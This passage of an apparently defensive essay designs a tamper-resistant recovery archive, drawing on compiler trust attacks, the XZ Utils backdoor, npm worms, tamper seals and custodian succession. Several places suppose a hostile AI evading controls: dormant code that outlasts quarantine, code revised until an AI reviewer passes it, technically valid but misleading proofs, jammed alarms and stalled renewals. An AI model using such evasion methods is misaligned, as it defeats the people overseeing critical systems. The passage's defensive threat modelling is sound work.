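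Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. It exposed a deliberately corrupted one, but at first it also failed to produce a match for GCC, a widely used compiler that turned out to be sound. GCC's build process was copying one component from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, contrary to its manual, and the cause took a long time to trace. An archive should therefore run the test before a catastrophe and store the exact settings that produced a match. Otherwise, survivors might discard a good compiler because of a harmless difference.

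### Building everything from 357 bytes

A more thorough approach is to start from a program small enough for people to check by hand and build every other tool from source code. Developers call this bootstrapping. Linux distributions, operating systems assembled from thousands of free programs, normally start from ready-made tools. According to the Guix project, which produces one such distribution, the traditional set is about 250 megabytes, which is nearly impossible to inspect.

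Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a chain of more than 22,000 build steps and components that starts with a 357-byte program. This program turns pairs of typed digits and letters into the bytes they represent, and it would fit on a single printed page. It builds a slightly more capable version of itself, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler. That compiler builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones.

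If the chain works as described, no compiler in it descends from an unexamined one that could carry Thompson's attack. But someone still has to read the source code at every step, and the chain had other gaps in 2023. A separate 25-megabyte program controlled the first builds, the builds ran on an existing Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and the chain covered only the processor family used in most desktop computers.

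In *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, Jansen (2025) built most of another distribution, NixOS, from a seed that people can check by hand, but some of its compilers still could not be built this way. In January 2026, a contributor to the NixOS developers' chat room *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) listed what the project still needed besides source code: the hardware and its firmware, a running kernel, the software that manages builds, and the seed. They added that an existing project could supply the kernel and the build software.

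That list probably covered the core tools and not every package. In *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK*, Zakaria (2026) found in July that the standard NixOS collection still built its Java tools with a 135-megabyte ready-made copy of Java. Guix builds them from source by going through 19 complete versions of Java in turn. Debian, one of the most widely used distributions, has further to go. In *Please review the draft for January's report*, Debian developer Levsen (2026) was still looking forward to a full-source bootstrap "eventually".

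The Java chain depends on long-abandoned programs, so an archive needs old versions as well as new ones. GitHub's Arctic vault, which stores the latest version of each project as of 2020, may lack many intermediate steps. An archive designed for bootstrapping should store the whole sequence in order, with the seed printed on paper.

Developers checked the seed of an earlier chain by building the compiler at its root using three distributions and three versions of GCC, and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this as the first known use of diverse double-compiling by anyone else, but thought it added only limited confidence because the systems were so similar.

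### How a patient stranger took over XZ Utils

None of these methods would catch malicious source code published by one of the project's own maintainers. This happened to XZ Utils, a small compression program included in most Linux distributions. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby before a second maintainer, using the name Jia Tan, added the malicious code.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public records. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first harmless improvement on October 29, 2021, and more followed, including one that fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022, other people began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a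 bigger role. Most of the complainers' email addresses have not been found anywhere else, so they were probably invented to pressure him.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time. On February 24, 2024, two years and four months after the first harmless improvement, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would let whoever controlled it run commands on many Linux machines without logging in.

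The programmer Andres Freund found the backdoor by chance while measuring the speed of something else. He noticed that failed logins were using too much processing time and taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Alden, 2024, *How the XZ backdoor works*). He published the discovery on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), when the compromised versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux distributions. If he had found it a few months later, they might have been on servers around the world.

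Other developers were about to remove the link between XZ and the login software, which would have made the backdoor useless. One security researcher speculated that this forced the attacker to act early. A better-tested backdoor might not have slowed anything down.

The attacker hid most of the code in files that looked like damaged test samples, and included the part that activated it in only the published release. Comparing the release with the project's public working copy would have shown the difference, though genuine releases often contain extra files too. An archive could also build programs without the test samples and refuse any file that nobody can read or regenerate from something readable.

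### A worm with valid papers

The major compromises of 2026 have been much faster. In May, attackers infected 84 versions of 42 packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. The packages belonged to TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reported that the malicious code stole developers' passwords and keys and spread to packages from other organizations.

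The attackers took control of TanStack's automatic release system without stealing its publishing password, and the system then published the infected packages with valid provenance records. These records are signed statements of where and how a package was built, and they were accurate because TanStack's own system had built the packages. An archive that accepted anything with a valid provenance record would have accepted the infected packages.

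Later the same month, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). One of the packages had about 1.1 million downloads a week. The worm also used stolen accounts to create more than 2,500 public GitHub projects. In November, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) reported another large campaign.

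An archive doesn't have to read 29 new versions a minute, which no review group could do. Security companies had described both of the May attacks by the end of the month, so waiting even a few weeks before adding new versions would have kept the infected packages out of an archive. XZ was different because the attacker spent years earning trust before publishing anything harmful.

### A safe path into the archive

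No archive is known to combine all the following precautions. Several come from Wheeler's advice on testing compilers, and the rest are inferences from the attacks above.

1. **Collection.** One group gathers the source code, its full history and everything needed to build it, from at least two independent places, and writes them to discs that nobody can rewrite.
2. **One-way transfer.** A courier takes the discs to an isolated site. No disc, drive or computer ever returns to the outside, and results leave only on paper.
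3. **Rebuilding.** Two teams that do not share equipment build the material from source with known-good tools already in the archive, and compare hashes.
4. **Inspection.** Another group reads what has changed since the last version the archive accepted.
5. **Quarantine.** The discs wait in a sealed store while people outside go on using and examining the same version.
6. **Approval.** Custodians who did none of the earlier work vote under the quorum for additions.
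7. **Storage.** Staff write the new generation to fresh film and put it beside the old one.

The machines in steps 3 and 4 should do no other work. Wheeler recommends rebuilding them from trustworthy media, keeping them off external networks, and running only the programs the test needs. A compromised computer could show a clean file while running a different one. Inspectors should therefore print important source code, or view it on a separate machine, and read a suspect computer's drive only after shutting that computer down.

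Inspectors who read only the oldest and newest versions of a compiler can miss what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker puts malicious code into the source of one version in between and deletes it from the next. If the compromised version was used to build the newest one, the attack may remain in the newest compiler's executable with no trace in its source. Inspectors can either read every version in between or build the newest one with the archive's older tools, so that the compromised version never runs.

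Separate groups make it harder for one person to repeat Jia Tan's success, because someone who wins the collectors' trust still has to get past people they have never dealt with. Separation would protect less against an AI that approached every group under different names.

Storing generations side by side limits the damage when these safeguards fail. If investigators discover in 2040 that the 2032 generation contains a backdoor, rebuilders can use the 2026 generation instead. They should start with the oldest generation that works on their equipment and take newer material only where they need it. Each generation should also contain everything needed to build it, so that a flaw in one does not make the next unusable.

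### What a quarantine period can achieve

New material waits in isolation for a quarantine period before it joins the archive. If people find half of the remaining hidden compromises every six months, a two-year quarantine would halve the number four times. One in sixteen, or about six in every 100, would still get through.

This assumes that every compromise is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that patient attackers made ten of the 100 and nobody ever finds those, while people find about 56% of the others every six months.

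| Time in quarantine | Still hidden if all are equally easy to find | Still hidden if ten are never found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 | 50 |
| 1 year | 25 | 28 |
| 2 years | 6 | 14 |
| 4 years | 0.4 | 10 |

The two cases look the same after six months, so an archive could not tell from its early results which one it faced. After four years, waiting has removed nearly all the careless attacks and none of the patient ones. A hostile AI would be patient almost by definition. If it knew the archive waited two years, it could write code that did nothing unusual for three years.

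Quarantine also depends on people using and studying copies outside the archive. People discovered the XZ backdoor because the compromised version was running on ordinary computers, where someone could notice slow logins. A program that few people use therefore gains little from two years of quarantine. If a catastrophe stops people from using and studying the outside copies, the archive should stop counting the time as quarantine.

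Repairs also restart the two-year wait. If someone finds an unintentional flaw after 20 months, the repaired version is new code and must wait another two years. An archive that always waited for the latest repair might never accept anything. It could instead accept the version that has finished its wait and add a printed description of the flaw, which a computer cannot execute.

A reasonable rule would make the wait depend on what the material could do. Maps and manuals might need only a few months. A compiler that will build everything else should wait several years and also be rebuilt and inspected, because a patient attacker could outlast the wait alone.

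### Whether to fix a cutoff date

AI systems now write a large share of new code, so an archive could refuse everything written after a certain date. There is a strong but limited argument for this: a hostile AI cannot have tampered with a file that was put out of everyone's reach before the AI existed. A copy of XZ from February 2020, when GitHub took its snapshot, would also predate Jia Tan's first contribution by almost 21 months.

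An early date does not make code safe. Thompson wrote his attack in 1975, and the Delphi worm is from 2009. Old code also contains accidental flaws that people have since discovered and published, and a hostile AI could exploit them once rebuilt systems rejoined a network. A strict cutoff date would also leave the archive further behind people's machines each year.

A file's date needs proof, because anyone can change the timestamp a computer attaches to it. A hash printed in a newspaper in 2020, or film that has stayed in a sealed vault since then, is much better evidence. An archive therefore can't easily choose an early cutoff now and collect old software to fit it. It can use only copies for which someone created such evidence at the time.

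The best use of a cutoff is probably to set aside a permanent early generation without banning later ones. Its compilers would help check new compilers, because they can't contain an attack invented after the cutoff. Wheeler warns that an older version of the same compiler makes a weaker check than an unrelated one, so the early generation should include several families of compilers. The archive would also need intermediate versions to build newer compilers, because new source code often uses features that old compilers don't support. GCC, for instance, has required a C++ compiler since 2013.

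### AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs

Reading source code is the slowest part of the intake path, and AI could speed it up a great deal. An AI reviewer could read the test files that people find tedious and compare every change in a project's history. But attackers have AI too. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's warning that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers have begun to probe AI systems that work with code.

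Suppose one update in 1,000 is compromised and an AI reviewer catches 90% of compromised updates. A clean verdict then lowers the chance of a compromise to about one in 10,000. But if attackers have access to the same reviewer, they can revise their code until it passes, so a clean verdict is no evidence that their code is safe. Wheeler suggested years ago that defenders keep secret some of their tools for finding deceptive code, so that attackers could never be sure of passing.

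An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval because people can check them more easily. If it flags a suspicious line, a person can judge that line without trusting the AI, but confirming its report that 50,000 lines are clean would require reading them all. An archive could therefore let an AI reviewer stop or delay an addition but never approve one. A compromised reviewer could still block good updates by raising repeated false alarms, so inspectors should be able to overrule it if they give their reasons in writing.

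Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this problem. Someone writes a mathematical proof about a program, for example that a compiler always translates source code faithfully, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. If every step is correct, the proof is valid whoever wrote it, even a hostile AI. Checking the steps is also far easier than finding them.

The checker is a program too, so a corrupted compiler could alter it to accept false proofs. Because checkers can be small, an archive could build one from the 357-byte seed, have unrelated teams write others, and require all of them to agree. Wheeler took a similar precaution by finding the proof of double-compiling with one tool and verifying it with another.

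People still have to decide whether the proof covers the right thing. Wheeler's proof was correct when the GCC test failed, but it did not apply because GCC's build process broke one of its assumptions. A hostile AI could exploit such a gap, for example by supplying a valid proof that a waterworks program never lets the pressure exceed a safe level, when the proof does not cover what the program does when connected to a network.

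### Hardware and firmware

All these checks run on chips that hardly anyone can inspect. Thompson warned that such an attack is harder to find at lower levels of a machine, and that one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect".

Microcode and firmware are software, so double-compiling can in principle cover them, but it requires the source code, which manufacturers often keep secret. An archive should favor equipment whose firmware source code is public, even if that equipment is slower, and treat any other firmware as stored but unchecked.

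A finished chip is harder to verify because nobody can compare two chips bit by bit. Wheeler suggests that electron microscopes might reveal whether a chip matches its design, but chips have small defects, so an untampered one could fail the test. There is often no complete design to compare it with, because chip designers use components from other companies under contracts that forbid them to see the details, and factories make further changes without telling the designers. A chip that passes is also little evidence that the next one from the same factory would pass.

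In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a malicious processor circuit that needed as little as one extra logic gate, the basic unit of a chip. A single factory employee could have added it. In 2019, researchers in Switzerland and the United States described an X-ray method that might map an entire chip without damaging it. This method could help an archive inspect a few sample chips, but survivors would probably not have the equipment.

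For now, using a variety of processors is a more practical defense than inspecting them. The two teams that rebuild new material could use processors that differ in manufacturer, design and decade, with each team producing code for the same target machine. If the hashes of their output match, an attacker could have tampered with it only by planting hidden circuits with the same effect in both teams' processors. The archive could store a few of these computers alongside the film, since even software that passed every check offers little protection on a compromised machine.

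## Inspections, rehearsals and succession over decades

An archive with sound software and rules can still be useless 30 years later because custodians die, companies close, and manufacturers stop repairing the devices that read the film or protect the keys. Reviewing the paperwork may not reveal these problems. PTI reviews its disaster procedure for the internet's root key every year, but according to its published change log, the reviews from 2022 to 2025 changed only the version number and the dates. Perhaps nothing else needed changing, or the reviews had become a formality. Someone would have to test the procedure to find out.

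### Proving that a share still exists

IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires the root key's seven share holders to submit a signed statement each year, along with evidence of the sealed bag and the card inside it.

One of the seven, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. At ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Kim Davies, who heads the IANA team, described what followed. Kaminsky had made the yearly statement faithfully but had kept the share's location secret, as the role required, and his family didn't know it either. IANA had no emergency contact and found relatives partly because they were giving interviews. After months of probate, they traced the share to a bank deposit box in New York, although Kaminsky had lived in San Francisco. The family flew to New York, had the box drilled open, and found the share still in its sealed bag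 from 2010.

The other six holders could have rebuilt the storage key without the seventh share. But issuing new shares requires all seven holders to meet in person, which the pandemic made impractical. Davies, who was in charge, told the workshop that any four shares would rebuild the key, but IANA's written procedures require five. Davies had probably misremembered the rule, which nobody had used for 11 years.

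The operator added a procedure for share holders who go missing that September. According to IANA, under the 2022 version holders keep records of where their shares are and should name an emergency contact. If a share comes back without good evidence of who has had it, the operator should treat it as compromised. At the workshop, Steve Crocker suggested dividing the record of each location among several people, so that no one person could look it up.

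A card in a sealed bag may also have stopped working. Nobody had tested the shares since 2010, and IANA now expects holders to bring their cards to a ceremony every five years for testing or replacement. An archive could test its shares more often without travel:

1. When the custodians first create the shares, they choose 30 random numbers for each one.
2. They calculate a hash of the share combined with each number, and give an auditor the numbers and hashes on paper.
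3. Each year, the auditor sends the holder the next number.
4. The holder calculates the hash on an isolated device and sends it back for comparison.

A thief who copied the auditor's list could pass the test but could not work out the share. The test also can't show that the holder has the only copy, so custodians would still need to refresh the shares periodically.

### What an inventory can miss

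NordGen removed the database entries for 12 samples it could not find in its 2023 review. An archive should keep such entries and mark them as missing, because deleting a record could hide a theft. In 2025 a box broke during shipping to Svalbard, and an inventory showed that four samples had disappeared. Records can also contain copying errors. NordGen's 2025 report gives the vault's total as 1,378,238 samples in several places and 1,378,328 in another, apparently because someone swapped two digits. The same mistake in a handwritten hash would make an intact file look altered.

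An international panel inspected the vault in February 2025 and called the handling and storage of the boxes "exemplary". Since the boxes are sealed, the panel presumably judged the premises and routines, not the contents. NordGen has also been fitting the boxes with strips of film that list their contents, which would help if the database were lost.

Custodians of film can check the contents directly, but reading every reel each year would wear out the film and exhaust the custodians. Suppose that five of the Arctic Code Vault's 188 reels had become unreadable. A random check of 20 reels would have a 43% chance of finding at least one of them, and five yearly checks of different reels would have a 98% chance. If an attacker had swapped only the reel with the compiler, one such check would have an 11% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore good at detecting decay, but custodians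 should also check the few most important reels every time.

### Seals in an unattended vault

Tests by Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory were even less encouraging than the five-minute average that Bunn and Sagan cited. To defeat a seal, in Johnston's definition, an attacker must open it and then reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without anyone detecting this. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported defeating all 94 kinds they studied. Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave results for 244 kinds, about 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards:

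| | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

More expensive and more advanced seals took hardly any longer to defeat. If each of the 188 reels had a typical seal, one practiced person could defeat them all in about two and a quarter hours, far less than the months an intruder might have in an unattended vault.

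Johnston found that simple countermeasures to attacks on seals usually exist, but inspectors need to know the likely attacks and to have seen examples. An archive could keep a set of defeated seals for training. It could also pay outsiders to attack its seals, and should be suspicious if they report no weaknesses, as Johnston would reject such an assessment.

"Anti-evidence" seals might suit a vault better than ordinary ones. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to erase that evidence. An anti-evidence seal, which Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, stores a secret from the start and erases it when someone opens the container. Their prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, displays the time of entry and a code for that minute. Opening the container erases the codes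 for all later times, so an intruder never learns the code the seal should show when inspectors arrive and can't fake it.

The code also proves that an inspector went to the vault, since the inspector has to report it to someone who knows the correct code. This would have been useful at Minot, where crews skipped their checks. Electronic seals would need new batteries and eventually replacement, though the team also built mechanical seals.

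An intruder can block an alarm signal, so Johnston and colleagues' system sends a short "All OK" code at regular intervals and treats a missing code as an alarm. A vault could send this code from a transmitter with no connection to its computers. A hostile AI could still jam the signal to cause false alarms, so a missing code should lead only to an inspection.

### Rehearsing a recovery

In a full rehearsal, people recover a working system using only what the archive holds. For example, a team that did not build the archive could take a reel, a film reader and a stored computer into an empty room, without phones or their own tools. They would try to read the film, build the compiler and use it to produce working firmware for a pump controller. An observer would record anything they needed that the archive lacked, such as a cable or a password. No software archive seems to have published the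 results of a rehearsal this complete.

Much smaller exercises have found serious gaps. At the same ICANN workshop, Stefan Ubbink of SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, said that staff had considered what they would do if they lost all their signing keys. They planned to restore the keys from backups, then realized that some keys had none. The software replaced one type of key automatically every 90 days, but staff made the backups by hand. SIDN now creates a year's keys in advance and backs them up together. Kaminsky's death similarly led Davies to realize that the root key's backups are in the same buildings as the devices they back up, so few disasters would destroy all the devices and leave a usable backup.

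A rehearsal puts the archive at risk. People handle the film, and a compromised reader could damage it. If they rebuild a real decryption key, malware could steal it. An attacker could also pass off a real opening as a drill.

The team limits these risks by rehearsing only with one sacrificial copy, which never goes back to the vault, and by using a dummy key to practice decrypting secret contents. The rules can then state that no drill uses a reference copy, so custodians would know that any request for one was either a real order or an attack.

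But success with a copy that has spent years in an office doesn't show that the sealed copies still work. An experiment at the Seed Vault avoids this problem by storing identical test samples of 14 crops in separate boxes. Staff will remove some every ten years for a century, starting in 2030, to see whether they germinate. The boxes also contain the starting measurements and testing instructions on paper.

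An archive could likewise store ten identical sets of film and pick one at random for each rehearsal. If two of the ten had become unreadable, the first rehearsal would have a 20% chance of using one of them, and five rehearsals would have a 78% chance of using at least one. But each rehearsal uses up a set, so ten sets would last only 50 years at one rehearsal every five years.

### Choosing and replacing custodians

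Turnover in the root key's 21 outside positions has been uneven. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, there were five handovers between 2010 and the end of 2021, then 14 in the next four years. Four people have served since 2010. A group appointed together tends to leave together, taking most of its experience with it. An archive could instead give its seven custodians seven-year terms and replace one each year. Newcomers could take part in a rehearsal before their terms began. The drawback is that more former custodians would know the procedures and might have copied a share.

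People volunteer for the root key's outside roles by sending IANA a statement of interest. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* describes several stages of evaluation before ICANN appointed eight new representatives in November 2025. IANA currently keeps a pool of 12 backups and expects new documents for background checks every five years.

Background checks may not stop an attacker who has decades to fill the positions one at a time. The risk depends on who chooses the successors. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of placing an ally whenever a position changes hands, and needs five of the seven positions. If independent outside bodies fill each vacancy, the attacker's chance of holding at least five positions at any given time is about 0.02%. If custodians name their own successors, the attacker keeps every position it gains, and its chance of holding at least five is about 54% after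 each position has changed hands ten times. Having the custodians elect newcomers by majority is safer, but an attacker who gained four positions could then fill every later vacancy.

Different institutions, such as a university library, an engineering society and a group of depositors, should each fill particular custodian positions. They could draw names by lot from a vetted pool. An attacker with two allies in a pool of 12 would have a one in six chance of winning the next vacancy and could not choose which vacancy an ally filled. Custodians should also treat outside pressure to replace a colleague as a warning, because such pressure helped the attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils.

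Removing a custodian needs similar care, since an attacker could use the process to get rid of honest custodians. The rules could list the grounds for removal, such as failing the yearly proof of possession, and require both the other custodians and the body that appointed the custodian to agree. If that body also chose the replacement, removing a custodian would not give the position to a rival group.

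### Changing the rules without capture

According to IANA, a committee at the root key's operator must approve and document every change to the key management policy. The outside representatives also have informal influence, which can stop good changes as well as bad ones. Davies recalled that the operator once dropped a proposal to add redundancy after the representatives rejected it.

An archive could require two votes, four years apart, for any change to who may open, alter or reconnect it. If one of its seven custodians were replaced each year, at most three of the original seven would remain for the second vote. If the change needed five votes each time, at least two newcomers would have to support it. Waiting four years would be too slow for fixing a faulty lock, so a single vote could approve a temporary repair that expired after a year. Temporary measures should never make it easier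 to destroy a reference copy or reconnect the archive.

Custodians at a remote site could go on using an old rulebook after it has been replaced, much as some systems keep trusting revoked keys. In Wessels and Arends (2026), about 3.5% of the systems that reported their trusted root keys still listed the 2010 key, which the operator had revoked in 2019. Each new version of the rulebook should have a date and a number, and a courier should collect the old copies.

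### Who pays, and what happens in 2027

Norway's agriculture ministry, NordGen and the Crop Trust run the Seed Vault under a ten-year agreement that took effect on July 1, 2017 and is therefore due to end in mid-2027. As of early December 2026, no decision about what will follow seems to have been made public. The Norwegian government's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone*, from 2026, still describes NordGen as the operational manager and the Crop Trust as a supporter. If the agreement lapsed, depositors would keep their separate contracts with the ministry, but the ministry would need someone to handle the seeds.

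NordGen's work on the vault cost only 3.78 million Swedish kronor in 2025, and it ended the year with 272,456 kronor in working capital, enough for less than four weeks at that rate. Depositors pay nothing to use the vault. Norway paid to build it and shares the running costs with the Crop Trust, which has an endowment and spends the returns from investing it.

| Source of money | What it would take to cover NordGen's 2025 costs | Main weakness |
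|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 126 million kronor, if it earned 3% a year after inflation | A financial collapse could wipe it out |
| State budget | 3.78 million kronor every year | A new government can cut it |
| One-off deposit fees | 81 kronor for each sample added that year | Income stops when deposits do |

Fees are the weakest of the three if the archive spends them as they arrive. NordGen expects yearly deposits to fall once the larger genebanks have sent most of their collections, and if deposits halved, the fee would have to double to raise the same amount. Investing the fees would turn them into a small endowment, but any charge could still keep out poorer depositors. NordGen notes that many genebanks already depend on outside support to prepare and send their seeds.

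An endowment seems best for routine work, because nobody has to approve the money every year. The state could pay for the building and large repairs. Neither would help much if a catastrophe made money worthless, so the archive should buy spare parts, batteries and film readers in advance.

A hostile AI could also exploit a renewal date without breaking any of the archive's rules, by persuading officials to postpone a decision until the mandate ran out. An agreement for a recovery archive should therefore stay in force until its parties sign a new one, and it should require them to start negotiating several years before the planned renewal.
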